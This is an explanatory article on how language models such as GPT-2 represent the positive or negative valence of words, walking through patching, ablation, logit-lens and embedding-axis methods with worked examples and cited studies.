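# Where language models store the positive or negative valence of words, and how it reaches their predictions

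## Word valence and the claim about where models keep it

A language model is a neural network that scores every item in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next in a text. Valence is the psychological term for how positive or negative a word or passage is. Given "I thought this movie was horrible. This movie is", a model ranks "terrible" above "great" as the next word. The network must therefore hold some information about the negative valence of "horrible", and that information must reach the point where the network scores the next word. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain the inner workings of trained networks, want to know where this information is and which parts of the network produce it.

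### Valence and its neighbours

In the 1950s, the psychologist Charles Osgood and his colleagues asked people to rate words on scales between opposites, such as heavy and light or good and bad. According to the survey *Sentiment Analysis* (Mohammad, 2020), the most prominent dimension in these ratings was evaluation (good to bad), followed by potency (strong to weak) and activity (active to passive). Later theories of emotion use much the same three dimensions. They are now called valence (pleasantness), arousal (calm to excited) and dominance (perceived power or control) (*Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space*, 2026).

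Researchers have collected large sets of human ratings for single words. "Happiness" and "vacation" score 8.5 for valence on a scale from 1 to 9 in the ratings that Warriner and colleagues published in 2013, according to *Using large language models to estimate features of multi-word expressions* (2024). Such ratings measure lexical valence, the valence a word has on its own. This often differs from contextual valence, the valence a word or passage has in its sentence. For example, the positive word "good" is part of a negative judgment in "was not good."

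Valence is easy to confuse with emotion category, arousal and topic. In Mohammad's sample lexicon entries, "death" and "shout" are both negative, but "death" is associated with sadness and "shout" with anger. "Calm" and "dull" are both among the words with the lowest arousal ratings, though most people find calm pleasant and dullness unpleasant. Mohammad's example for topic is a speaker who says that the war in Syria has created a refugee crisis. The event is negative, but the speaker may be grieving or may be reading the news aloud.

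An experiment can confuse a word's valence with its specific meaning or emotional intensity, and the mistake can go unnoticed. If part of the network responds to "hated" but not to "enjoyed", it may be responding to negativity, to hatred in particular, or to strong feeling. Telling these apart requires testing a range of words that also vary in specific meaning and intensity.

### The running prompt

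Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, wrote a test sentence that will serve as the example throughout:

"I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is"

The negative version replaces "incredible" with "horrible" and "enjoyed" with "hated". The full set of prompts uses 85 adjectives and 8 verbs, and the adjective and verb in each prompt always have the same valence. A model should continue the positive version with a word like "great" and the negative version with a word like "terrible". Tigges and colleagues wanted the simplest task that would bring out valence in small models through next-word prediction alone, with no extra training. Their main models come from the GPT-2 and Pythia families and range from 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

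The prompt's simplicity is a limitation, because a model could do well on it with very crude methods. The prompt contains no negation or irony, and the adjective has the same valence in context as it does on its own.

### From "horrible" to the next word

Both families are transformers, the dominant design for language models. A transformer is a stack of similar layers between an input table and an output table. GPT-2 small has 12 such layers. Before the first layer, a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. In GPT-2 small, the running prompt fills 19 positions, numbered from 0. A start-of-text marker is at position 0, the adjective at position 6, the verb at position 9, the second "movie" at position 17 and the final "is" at position 18.

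Each token selects one row of the embedding matrix, the input table. The row is a vector, a list of some hundreds of numbers in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. At this stage the vector at position 6 depends on the word "horrible" (and, in GPT-2, on its place in the text) and on nothing else in the sentence. It is also the first state of the residual stream, the running vector that each position keeps all the way up the stack. Every layer adds to the stream:

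$$x^{(l)} = x^{(l-1)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}$$

Here $x^{(l)}$ is the stream at one position after layer $l$, and the two added terms are the outputs of the layer's two parts. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself and keeps what each layer adds available to later layers unless one of them deletes it.

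The attention part moves information between positions. It consists of several heads that work in parallel. At position $i$ a head gives a weight to each position up to and including $i$, multiplies the streams there by a matrix of its own, and adds the weighted sum to the stream at $i$. In the notation of Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, one head contributes

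$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{i,j}\, x_j^{(l-1)} W_{OV}$$

where the $a_{i,j}$ are the weights and $W_{OV}$ is the head's matrix. A head that gives position 6 a large weight when it works at position 17 can copy something about "horrible" into the stream above "movie".

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position separately and moves no information between positions. In the standard layout, it receives the stream after attention has added to it, multiplies it by one matrix, applies a non-linear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix, which gives $g(xW_{in})W_{out}$. Ferrando and colleagues describe a common interpretation in which each column of the first matrix detects a pattern, and the matching row of the second is what the layer adds when that pattern occurs. Such a layer could contain a detector for unpleasant adjectives, for example.

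After the last layer, the model normalises the stream at position 18 and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, an output table with one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The products are the next-word scores, or logits, which the softmax function turns into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the whole calculation as $\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(x^{(L)}))$, with $\mathrm{LN}$ for the normalisation, $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix and $L$ for the last layer.

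The twin prompts have different tokens only at positions 6 and 9, so every other position starts with the same vector in both runs. Each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so the runs are identical at positions 0 to 5 and first differ at position 6. If the streams at the final "is" differ, attention must have brought the difference there from the adjective or the verb, directly or through positions in between.

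### The logit difference

Many words would express the same verdict, so it makes little sense to watch the score of "great" alone. Tigges and colleagues take $n$ positive next words and $n$ negative ones and average the gap:

$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\mathrm{logit}(x;\,t_i^{pos}) - \mathrm{logit}(x;\,t_i^{neg})\right]$$

A value above zero means that the model favours the positive words after prompt $x$. For a single pair, if "great" scores 2 points more than "terrible", softmax makes "great" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable. Tigges and colleagues prefer this measure to accuracy because it captures shifts too small to change which word scores higher. The twin prompts also mark the two ends of a scale, so an experimenter can express an intervention's effect as how far it moves the model from one end towards the other.

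The measure covers only the words on the two lists. "This movie is" can also continue with "about" or "a", and an intervention could make those words more likely without changing the logit difference.

Because the stream is a sum and the unembedding is a linear map, the logit difference splits into a sum too: so much from the embedding, so much from each head, so much from each MLP layer (provided one treats the scaling in the final normalisation as fixed). Attribution methods build on this. The same algebra shows something about what the output step can use. Write $\bar{u}_{pos}$ and $\bar{u}_{neg}$ for the average unembedding vectors of the two word lists. Leaving aside any constant terms, the logit difference is then

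$$\mathrm{LD}(x) = \mathrm{LN}(x^{(L)}) \cdot (\bar{u}_{pos} - \bar{u}_{neg})$$

Only the part of the final stream that lies along this direction affects the scores of these words. The stream can therefore fully encode valence along another direction without changing those scores.

### Three meanings of "where"

The question of where a model keeps the valence of "horrible" has at least three readings.

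The question of where a model stores a word's valence can be about its weights, its activations, or its use of those activations. The weights are the parameters set during training, which are the same for every prompt. For these, the question is which ones make "horrible" a negative word for the model. The activations are the vectors the model computes while processing a particular prompt. For these, the question is at which positions, and after which layers, an observer could tell from the residual stream that the word was negative. Researchers usually investigate this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the activations. The question about use is which of those activations affect the next-word scores.

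A model's activations can contain information that the model doesn't use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) shows this in a much simpler task, processing sequences of nested brackets. Probes recovered three quantities from the transformers' activations: the nesting depth, a distance, and which open bracket was on top of the stack (the one that has to close next). Removing the directions in the stream that the probes had found for depth and distance left performance almost unchanged, but blocking attention to the top bracket made it collapse, so the model relied on only the last of the three. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports the reverse in vision transformers that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from them.

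*Learning to Read Out* (2026) offers a geometric explanation of how a model's residual stream can contain information without affecting its predictions. A probe learns its own direction from the researcher's labels, whereas the model's output step can use only the difference between the unembedding vectors of the competing answers. Early in Pythia-6.9B's training, the activations encode whether a subject is singular or plural before the model's output reflects it. Later training aligns the two directions.

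Activations can also fail to show where the weights hold a fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completes correctly. For each fact, they scrambled the subject's embedding and then restored the original MLP activations a few layers at a time to see which layers brought back the right answer. Separately, they rewrote the weights of single MLP layers to replace the fact with a false one. Edits did not work best at the layers where restoration worked best, as they should have if activations showed where the weights hold a fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the restoration results raised this to 94.8%.

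In the same experiment, edits scored above 96% at every layer that Hase and colleagues tried except the last. A fact can hardly be stored equally in all of those layers, so changing a weight and seeing the answer change does not prove that the weight held the answer before.

### The common answer as four premises

The usual account of valence assigns different roles to early and late layers. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, Hatua (2025) hypothesizes that early layers (0 to 3 of the 12) detect the valence of single words regardless of their surroundings, and that later layers adjust it to the context. Hatua traces this idea to studies of BERT, an older text-encoding model, in which early layers seemed to handle surface features and later ones meaning. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) also treats it as general knowledge that early layers do "low-level lexical processing". Together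 with the step at which the model picks its next word, this account has four premises, which the following sections test separately.

1. A word's lexical valence is available early, at the word's own position.
2. Early parameters put it there.
3. Attention carries it forward.
4. Late components turn it into evaluative words.

Each premise has a weak reading that is almost certainly true and a stronger one that needs evidence. The weak reading of the first premise is that the streams above "incredible" and "horrible" differ from the start, as they do for any two different words. The strong reading is that positive words in general share a difference from negative ones, so that a single rule could sort words that weren't used to derive it. The simplest form of this difference would be a valence direction, a line in activation space along which positive and negative text separate.

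The second premise goes further than the first, though it seems to follow from it. Everything in the stream after layer 3 came from the embedding matrix or the layers up to that point, but the second premise adds that these parameters produce most of the valence information and that later layers do not compute the word's valence afresh. It does not specify which early parameters matter. The embedding matrix may already separate good words from bad ones, or the first MLP layers may have to do it.

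Given how the twin prompts differ, attention certainly carries something forward, but what it carries is an open question. Heads may move a general signal of negativity, or they may copy the identity of the word "horrible", with later layers determining whether the word is positive or negative. The signal may also go directly to the final "is" or through an intermediate position, such as the second "movie".

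The fourth premise assumes that a conversion takes place. It would be false if valence arrived at position 18 already encoded along the direction from "terrible" to "great", because the unembedding matrix alone would then produce the right ranking. It would also be false if the conversion happened halfway through the layers.

A model could even complete the running prompt correctly without using a general valence signal. Attention could copy "horrible" to the final position, where a late MLP layer would raise the score of "terrible" because the two words appear in similar contexts. A probe might still cleanly separate good words from bad ones in the model's early layers, but the prediction wouldn't depend on that separation.

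## What patching and attribution can show about location

Researchers find out what a prediction depends on either by changing activations while the model runs and measuring the effect on the logit difference, or by splitting the logit difference into the amounts each component adds. These methods can identify different locations in the same model. An invented example, small enough to check by hand, shows why.

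Suppose the twin prompts differ in one word, an adjective. The embedding writes +2 on a valence axis at the adjective's position if the word is positive and −2 if it is negative. The first MLP layer adds +1 or −1 to match. Nothing else changes the value on this axis until layer 7, where an attention head copies half of the total to the last position. Each unit there contributes 2 to the logit difference, so the difference is $(2+1)\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2 = +3$ after the positive prompt and −3 after the negative one. Two thirds of the valence comes from the embedding and one third from the first MLP, and the attention head only moves it.

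### Activation patching

Activation patching takes three runs. The experimenter runs the model on the positive prompt and saves its activations, runs it on the negative prompt for a baseline, and then runs the negative prompt again while overwriting one chosen activation with the saved value. The model recomputes everything downstream of the change. A common score is the share of the gap between the two prompts that the patch closes:

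$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LD}_{patched} - \mathrm{LD}_{neg}}{\mathrm{LD}_{pos} - \mathrm{LD}_{neg}}$$

In the invented model the gap is 6 logits, and the patches come out as follows.

| Activation copied from the positive run | What happens | Logit difference | Restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream at the adjective, anywhere before layer 7 | The head reads +3 | +3 | 100% |
| Residual stream at the adjective, after layer 7 | The head has already read −3 | −3 | 0% |
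| Output of the first MLP at the adjective | The head reads −2 + 1 = −1 | −1 | 33% |
| Output of the layer-7 head at the last position | The patch replaces −1.5 with +1.5 | +3 | 100% |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, call this procedure denoising when it puts activations from a "clean" prompt into a "corrupted" one, and noising when it puts corrupted activations into the clean prompt. With valence, either prompt in the pair can serve as the clean one. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore a behaviour, and noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it. For the first MLP in the example, denoising and noising both give 33% because the contributions add up.

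Noising and denoising can give different results when components combine in other ways. Suppose the head passed on a positive signal whenever either the embedding or the MLP was positive. Noising one of them would then change nothing, because the other would be enough. If the head needed both to be positive, denoising one of them would change nothing. An unchanged output therefore doesn't show that the patched component lacks the relevant information. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts these methods for non-experts, takes an unchanged output to mean that the information was encoded elsewhere, which would be wrong for a head that needs both inputs.

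### Patching one direction or one path

The stream at the adjective holds much more than valence, including which word it is and its part of speech. Directional patching replaces only the component along a unit vector $v$:

$$a_{patched} = a_{neg} + (v\cdot a_{pos} - v\cdot a_{neg})\,v$$

In the example, patching along the valence axis before layer 7 restores 100%, and patching everything except that axis restores nothing. The split would rarely be this clean in a real model.

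Path patching changes an activation for only one of the later components that use it, whereas an ordinary patch changes it for all of them. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) describes this as extending patching to the edges of the computational graph. In the example, an ordinary patch of the embedding restores 100%, because the first MLP recomputes its output from the new word. If the experimenter patches only the path from the embedding to the head, the MLP's output stays at −1, the head receives +2 − 1 = +1, and the restored share is 67%. This share is the embedding's direct contribution, excluding its effect through the MLP. An earlier version of *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) used repeated path patching to find the attention heads that handle the running prompt in GPT-2 small.

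A patch can also change where heads attend. Suppose that the layer-7 head gave positive adjectives an attention weight of 0.5 but negative ones only 0.3, with logit differences of +3 and −1.8. Patching the adjective from negative to positive would then move the output by 4.8 logits. With the attention weights frozen at 0.3, the same patch would move it by only 3.6, because the other 1.2 logits come from the head attending more strongly to the new word. Freezing attention separates the effect of what a head copies from the effect of where it attends. Tigges and colleagues froze attention when they patched commas, since reduced attention to the commas could otherwise have prevented the effect.

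### Ablation

Ablation replaces a component's output without using a second prompt. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros, and mean ablation replaces it with its average over a dataset. In the example, the first MLP's average output over equal numbers of positive and negative adjectives is 0, so both methods lower the logit difference after the positive prompt from +3 to +2.

Zero ablation and mean ablation give different results if the component also writes something that is the same for every adjective. Zero ablation removes this constant part, and if later layers depend on it, the resulting damage may be unrelated to valence. Mean ablation leaves it in place. Heimersheim and Nanda call mean ablation slightly more principled, because zero has no special meaning for an activation, but they prefer patching between prompts to either. A well-chosen pair of prompts differs only in the property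 under study, and patching tends to keep the model closer to its normal states than ablation does.

Directional ablation removes an activation's component along one direction, or replaces it with its average, and leaves everything else at that position unchanged. It can test whether a model relies on a valence direction.

### Direct logit attribution and the logit lens

Direct logit attribution calculates each term of the sum into which the final logit difference splits. If component $c$ adds the vector $c_{last}$ to the stream at the last position, and $\sigma$ is the scaling factor of the last normalisation in the actual run, its share is

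$$\mathrm{DLA}(c) = \frac{c_{last}}{\sigma}\cdot(\bar{u}_{pos}-\bar{u}_{neg})$$

In the invented model, attribution assigns all 3 logits to the layer-7 head. The embedding and the first MLP get none for what they wrote at the adjective, because only the head moved that information to the last position. This correctly identifies which component wrote to the output, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the model works out valence in layer 7.

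The logit lens applies the output step to the stream after an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there:

$$\mathrm{LD}^{(l)} = \mathrm{LN}(x^{(l)})\cdot(\bar{u}_{pos}-\bar{u}_{neg})$$

At the last position of the positive prompt, it gives 0 up to layer 6 and +3 from layer 7. At the adjective, it might give 0 at every layer, because the valence axis there need not align with the difference between the output vectors for "great" and "terrible". The head's matrix could map one to the other.

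The lens can also give a strong early signal that the model doesn't use. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026) studied algebra and calculus solutions in which a model writes one wrong plus or minus sign. In five open models of 14 to 72 billion parameters, they measured how far the written sign led the other one at each layer. In some Qwen-2.5-72B cases, this lead peaked before any layer had run, because the embedding of the token just before the sign already leaned towards a minus. That lean collapsed in the middle of the network, and the written sign took a lasting lead only at 95 to 99% of the depth. A lens peak at the embedding of "horrible" could have an equally trivial cause. Agarwal and colleagues caught the problem by finding the layer from which the lead stayed positive.

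### Attribution patching

A full sweep over layers, positions and heads can take thousands of patched runs. For large models, Heimersheim and Nanda suggest fast approximations such as attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a gradient:

$$\Delta\mathrm{LD} \approx (a_{pos}-a_{neg})\cdot\left.\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{LD}}{\partial a}\right|_{a_{neg}}$$

The gradient measures how fast the logit difference changes when the activation changes slightly. One backward pass computes it for every activation, so two forward passes and one backward pass can replace the whole sweep.

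However, the method assumes that the network's output changes linearly between the two prompts. At the adjective in the example, each unit on the valence axis adds 1 logit to the final output. The first MLP's output differs by 2 between the prompts, so the estimate is 2 logits out of 6, the correct 33%. For the embedding, the estimate's accuracy depends on how the MLP works. If the MLP adds half of whatever it receives, the embedding's gradient is 1.5, and the estimate is $4\times1.5=6$ logits, which is also correct. But if the MLP writes +1 for any positive input and −1 for any negative one, a small change around −2 doesn't affect its output, so its gradient is zero. The estimate then falls to 4 logits, or 67%, although the real patch restores 100%. Experimenters can guard against this error by running real patches on the components with the largest estimates and on a sample of those with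 estimates near zero.

### Why the valenced word dominates early layers

At the input to the first layer, the prompts differ only in the vector at the adjective. Replacing that vector amounts to replacing the word, so the patch must reproduce the positive output exactly. The early 100% in the table therefore doesn't show that the model stores valence in its first layers. The patch would give the same result for any other property that differs between the two words, and even in an untrained network with random weights, as long as the two prompts gave different logits.

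The effect stays at 100% until attention has started to carry the difference to other positions, so any single-word layer sweep of this kind will start at its ceiling, whether in GPT-2, Llama or Qwen. The point where the curve falls is informative because it indicates when later positions have received the information they use from the adjective.

The fall doesn't show which component wrote the valence. Suppose the model were modified so that the embedding and the first MLP wrote nothing on the valence axis, and the MLP in layer 5 wrote all 3 units based on the word's identity. A patch in layer 2 would still restore 100%, because it would supply the positive word's identity and layer 5 would compute the valence from that. The sweep would be identical to the original model's. Patching the output of each MLP separately would distinguish the two models. So would patching only the valence axis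 in layer 2, which would restore 100% in the original model and 0% in the modified one.

The two versions of the running prompt differ in both an adjective and a verb, so patching only the adjective can restore less than 100%, even at the input. Patching both words at the input is guaranteed to restore 100%.

Patching every position at one layer is less informative still. The later layers depend only on the residual streams they receive, so they compute exactly what they did in the positive run, and the score is 100% at any layer in any model. Patching only one direction at every position is a useful test, because the score can then be lower than 100%.

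A strong effect in a late component is just as easy to misread. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that a patched component's output was computed from clean versions of all the earlier components. Copying the output of the layer-7 head therefore restores the full logit difference, even though the head plays no part in recognising a positive word.

The choice of words matters too, because a patch traces whatever differs between the prompts. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, swapping Angela Merkel for Joe Biden in a sentence about leaders won't find the components that respond to political leaders in general, because both are political leaders. A patch between "incredible" and "horrible" alone can't show that the transferred signal was valence, because the words differ in other ways as well. Fitting a direction on some adjectives and testing it on others gives better evidence, since the two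 sets don't share the same word-specific differences.

A patch can raise the restoration score just by damaging the model. If the invented model can no longer distinguish positive from negative words after a patch, its logit difference rises from −3 to 0, which counts as 50% restored on the usual scale. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the logits of the individual answers as well as the difference between them.

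### Self-repair and redundancy

Ablation can understate a component's role because other components make up for its loss. For example, GPT-2 small can predict "Mary" as the recipient in a sentence where Mary and John go shopping and John then hands some milk to someone. It relies on heads that copy the right name to the last position, but when researchers ablate these heads, backup heads that normally do little take over. Heimersheim and Nanda cite research on this "Hydra effect" in which other components made up for about 70% of the lost contribution.

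With a backup of that size, ablating the layer-7 head in the example would lower the logit difference only from 3 to 2.1. Direct attribution in the undamaged model would still credit the head with all 3 logits, and the mismatch would suggest self-repair. Heimersheim and Nanda argue that the original component usually remains visible because the compensation is partial. Denoising can also show that a component is sufficient even when a backup makes it unnecessary.

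Several components may also contribute to the same effect in an undamaged model. In Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model, Agarwal and colleagues found that about 15 layers all wrote the sign, with a median lead of 17.8 logits. Removing one layer's contribution from such a sum would change little, and searching for the single most important layer would miss most of the mechanism.

A model can store a variable in one or two directions even when the process that writes it is spread across several components. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) reports two tasks in which a model updates a stored state step by step. In both, one or two directions out of 3,584 were enough to change the state. Removing a single attention connection in layer 22 eliminated 94% of the effect in one task, but no single component accounted for more than 24% in the other. Finding one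 valence direction would therefore not imply that one head or one MLP layer writes it.

### The subspace illusion

Directional patching can create a signal path that the model doesn't normally use. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) demonstrates this with a network whose three hidden units hold $(x, 0, x)$ for an input $x$. Its output is $2h_2+h_3$, which equals $x$. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The unit $h_2$ could affect the output but is dormant because it is always 0, so only $h_3$ carries the signal to the output.

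Patching a run with $x=1$ from a run with $x=5$, along the diagonal between $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden state from $(1,0,1)$ to $(3,2,1)$ and the output to $2\times2+1=5$. The output changes because the patch takes the difference in the disconnected unit, $h_1$, and writes part of it onto the dormant unit, $h_2$. An experimenter would mistakenly think that the diagonal carries the input.

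Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task, where the model needs to know which name came first. They trained a direction in the hidden activations of the layer-8 MLP, and patching along it reduced the logit difference between the names by 46.7%. Patching the entire MLP activation increased the difference by 8%. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 hidden dimensions can't affect the MLP's output, because its second matrix compresses them into a residual stream of 768. Removing the part of the direction that lay in those dimensions lowered the effect to 13.5%. Patching along a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 reduced the difference by 140.7%, or by 127.5% after a comparable removal. A reduction above 100% means that the average preference reversed. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching for such directions in the residual stream, since every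 update to a position passes through it.

The main objection in Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, is that a genuine direction can also overlap with disconnected dimensions. Their example is $h_3$ itself. When they remove the part of it that can't affect the output and patch along the rest, the output rises from 1 to only 1.8, which is 20% of the full effect. However, they leave the remaining vector at its reduced length, and the patching formula requires a unit vector. At unit length, the hidden state becomes $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is 5, so the numerical counterexample fails. But the illusory diagonal also gives 5 when rescaled this way, so the test can't separate a real direction from a false one in this network. This supports the reply's broader warning against relying on the test alone.

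Wu and colleagues also object that the MLP direction in GPT-2 small flipped only 4.2% of predictions, which they regard as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often share a signal, so one can matter without flipping the answer by itself. The two groups largely agree on location. In Wu and colleagues' own tests on GPT-2, a direction in the residual stream after layer 8 produced the expected answer in about 70% of cases, compared with 4% for the MLP activations.

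Tigges and colleagues looked for their valence direction in the residual stream, where this risk is lower. If someone found a valence direction inside a middle MLP layer, they could check it by patching the whole layer. If that had little or no effect, the direction would be suspect, although two real signals in the layer could also cancel out.

### Whether location predicts where editing works

The GPT-J results of Hase and colleagues suggest that changing a model at some location and seeing its behaviour change is not a reliable way to confirm that information is stored there. At layer 6, the default layer for the editing method they used, facts with stronger localisation results were slightly harder to rewrite (a correlation of −0.13), and at most layers the correlation was close to zero. When they redesigned the editing task to resemble the localisation test, with a scrambled subject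 and the correct answer as the target, localisation results were related to editing success, but the choice of layer still predicted success much better.

Makelov and colleagues offer an explanation. They show that such an edit, which adds a rank-one matrix to an MLP's weights, is closely related to patching one direction in that MLP. In GPT-2 XL, they approximated these edits with interventions on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of each direction, the edits almost entirely stopped working. An edit can therefore succeed by activating a dormant pathway through a layer that doesn't store the fact.

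Changing activations at a location can also succeed without showing that a concept is stored there. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) examines attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthfulness. The best possible intervention at those heads steered the model's answers about as well as full retraining for the same purpose. But the best intervention at 16 randomly chosen heads was often just as effective, so the success at the original heads was no evidence that they stored truthfulness.

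Agarwal and colleagues show that locating where a model writes a plus or minus sign does not guarantee that an intervention will correct it. They found that all five models they studied write the sign in their late layers, then subtracted a sign direction from the residual stream. In Llama-3.3-70B, this corrected 13 of 14 new calculus errors in which the model had wrongly written a minus. In Phi-4, it corrected almost none, although the localisation was equally clear.

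Knowing the location can still help someone change a model. In *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026), a study of mistakes by AI agents, a localised weight edit to a Qwen model trained 3.3 million parameters and left a burden score of 0.225, close to the 0.205 left by a broader edit that trained 15 million (lower is better). The localised edit also did less damage elsewhere. Results for other model families were mixed.

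If adding a "negative" direction at some layer made the model's text gloomier, that would show that later layers respond to the direction, but not that the model normally writes the valence of "horrible" at that layer. To test that, an experimenter has to patch the outputs of individual components with values the model produces by itself, and compare the result with the same patch at other layers.

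## Valence in the token embeddings and the first MLP layers

The first parameters that act on a word are those in its row of the embedding matrix. If these rows already separate positive words from negative ones, a word's valence is available at its position before any layer runs, and it must come from the embedding matrix. The first MLP layer is the next place valence could be stored, because it can add to the valence in the row or write a separate representation of it.

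### Static word vectors

Programs that predate transformers, such as word2vec and GloVe, give each word one vector based on the words that appear near it in a large collection of text. The vector is the same in every sentence, so any valence it holds is lexical valence.

In 2017, Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan tested such vectors for pleasant and unpleasant associations in *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*. They adapted a psychological test in which people sort words faster when flowers share a response key with pleasant words than when they share one with unpleasant words. For a word vector $w$, they took its average cosine similarity to a list $A$ of pleasant words and subtracted its average similarity to a list $B$ of unpleasant ones:

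$$s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{a\in A}\cos(w,a) - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{b\in B}\cos(w,b)$$

Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point the same way, on a scale from −1 to 1. By this measure, flowers were more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects were, and musical instruments more than weapons. The training data had no labels for pleasantness, so these associations came only from which words occur together.

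This doesn't guarantee the same result for a transformer, because training adjusts the embedding matrix together with all the layers above it. Those layers could compute valence, in which case the matrix would only need to give each word a distinct vector.

### Evaluation axes in the embeddings of large models

The embedding matrices of recent models do contain valence, as Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025), in *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, found. They built an axis for each of 28 scales, such as good–bad and kind–cruel, from ten pairs of opposites:

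$$d = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\frac{e_j^{+}-e_j^{-}}{\lVert e_j^{+}-e_j^{-}\rVert}$$

Here $e_j^{+}$ and $e_j^{-}$ are the embedding rows of the two words in a pair. A word's score on the scale is the cosine similarity between its row and $d$. Kozlowski and colleagues compared these scores with a survey in which an average of 24 Americans rated each word on each scale. All 301 words were single tokens.

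In Gemma-3 models of 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters, the correlations between scores and ratings ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the scale, so the scores account for roughly 9% to 49% of the variation in the ratings (the correlation squared). Llama-3 and Qwen-2.5 models of up to 72 billion parameters gave similar but moderately weaker results. Kozlowski and colleagues then looked for the few dimensions that explain most of the variation across all 28 scales. In all three Gemma models, the first dimension was evaluation and the good–bad scale contributed most to it, so valence is the main thing these scales have in common, as it was in Osgood's ratings.

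In the same experiments, Kozlowski and colleagues tested for a causal effect by shifting a word's embedding row along one axis by 35% of its length, restoring its original length, and asking the model to choose between two opposites on another axis. In their example, they move "winter" towards "beautiful" and ask whether the model associates it more with "kind" or "cruel". The more closely two axes were aligned, the more a shift along one changed the answers on the other. For the most aligned pairs, the average change was 10 percentage points in Gemma-3-1B, and the effects in the larger models were smaller but clear. The embedding row can therefore influence evaluative answers. However, the first MLP also reads the altered row, so we can't tell from this test whether later layers use the row directly or through that MLP.

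There is also some doubt about why the valence is in the matrix. GPT-2 and Gemma-3 use the same matrix for input and output. At the output, "great" and "wonderful" need similar vectors because they fit the same gaps in a text, so the valence might be there to help the model predict words rather than process them as input. But Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B have separate matrices, and the results of Kozlowski and colleagues also held for these models' input tables, so prediction alone can't explain the valence there.

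*Emo-H2A* (2026), a project that uses a language model's internal states to control a robot's face, measured valence in the output table instead. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, which also uses one matrix for input and output, words' positions along an axis built from Chinese words had a rank correlation of 0.823 with human valence ratings. The test words probably made this easier than the survey's did, because the project grouped them by the dimension on which they stood out most.

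The match with human ratings may improve in later layers. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared human ratings of 360 words on 32 scales with activations from layer 8 of Llama 3.2 3B and layer 40 of Llama 3.1 70B. The weakest correlations were above 0.3, and the strongest were above 0.8, higher than any in the embeddings. But the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the later study averaged activations over whole prompts that asked the model to define a word or give its associations. Some of the improvement could come from those prompts.

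### Sorting words at each layer

Tigges and colleagues tested the first premise at every stage of GPT-2 small. They took the residual stream vectors at the adjectives in the movie prompt and divided them into two clusters with k-means, which groups nearby vectors without using positive or negative labels. They then checked whether the same division separated positive from negative words among adjectives not used in the fitting, verbs from the same prompt, and adverbs in "The traveller [adverb] walked to their destination."

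| Residual stream in GPT-2 small | New adjectives | Verbs | Adverbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| After 1 layer | 100% | 100% | 55% |
| After 4 layers | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| After 5 layers | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| After 6 layers | 100% | 100% | 84% |
| After 11 layers | 92% | 100% | 61% |
| After 12 layers | 33% | 58% | 32% |

The adjective result supports the strong reading of the first premise. A rule fitted to some adjectives correctly sorts others into positive and negative, so the two groups differ in a consistent way in the embedding itself. The rule even works for most verbs.

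These tests seem to have been small. Every adjective and verb score is a multiple of 1/12, and every adverb score is a multiple of 1/38, so there may have been only 12 test items each for adjectives and verbs, and 38 for adverbs. If so, the 83% for verbs means two mistakes, and the perfect score one layer later is weak evidence that the first layer improved anything.

The 50% accuracy for adverbs is no better than guessing, but their embeddings may still encode valence. Adverbs may differ from adjectives in a way that puts them all on the same side of the boundary. Half of them would then be sorted correctly, even if the positive ones lay further along the valence axis than the negative ones. Checking whether positive adverbs rank above negative ones along that axis would settle this.

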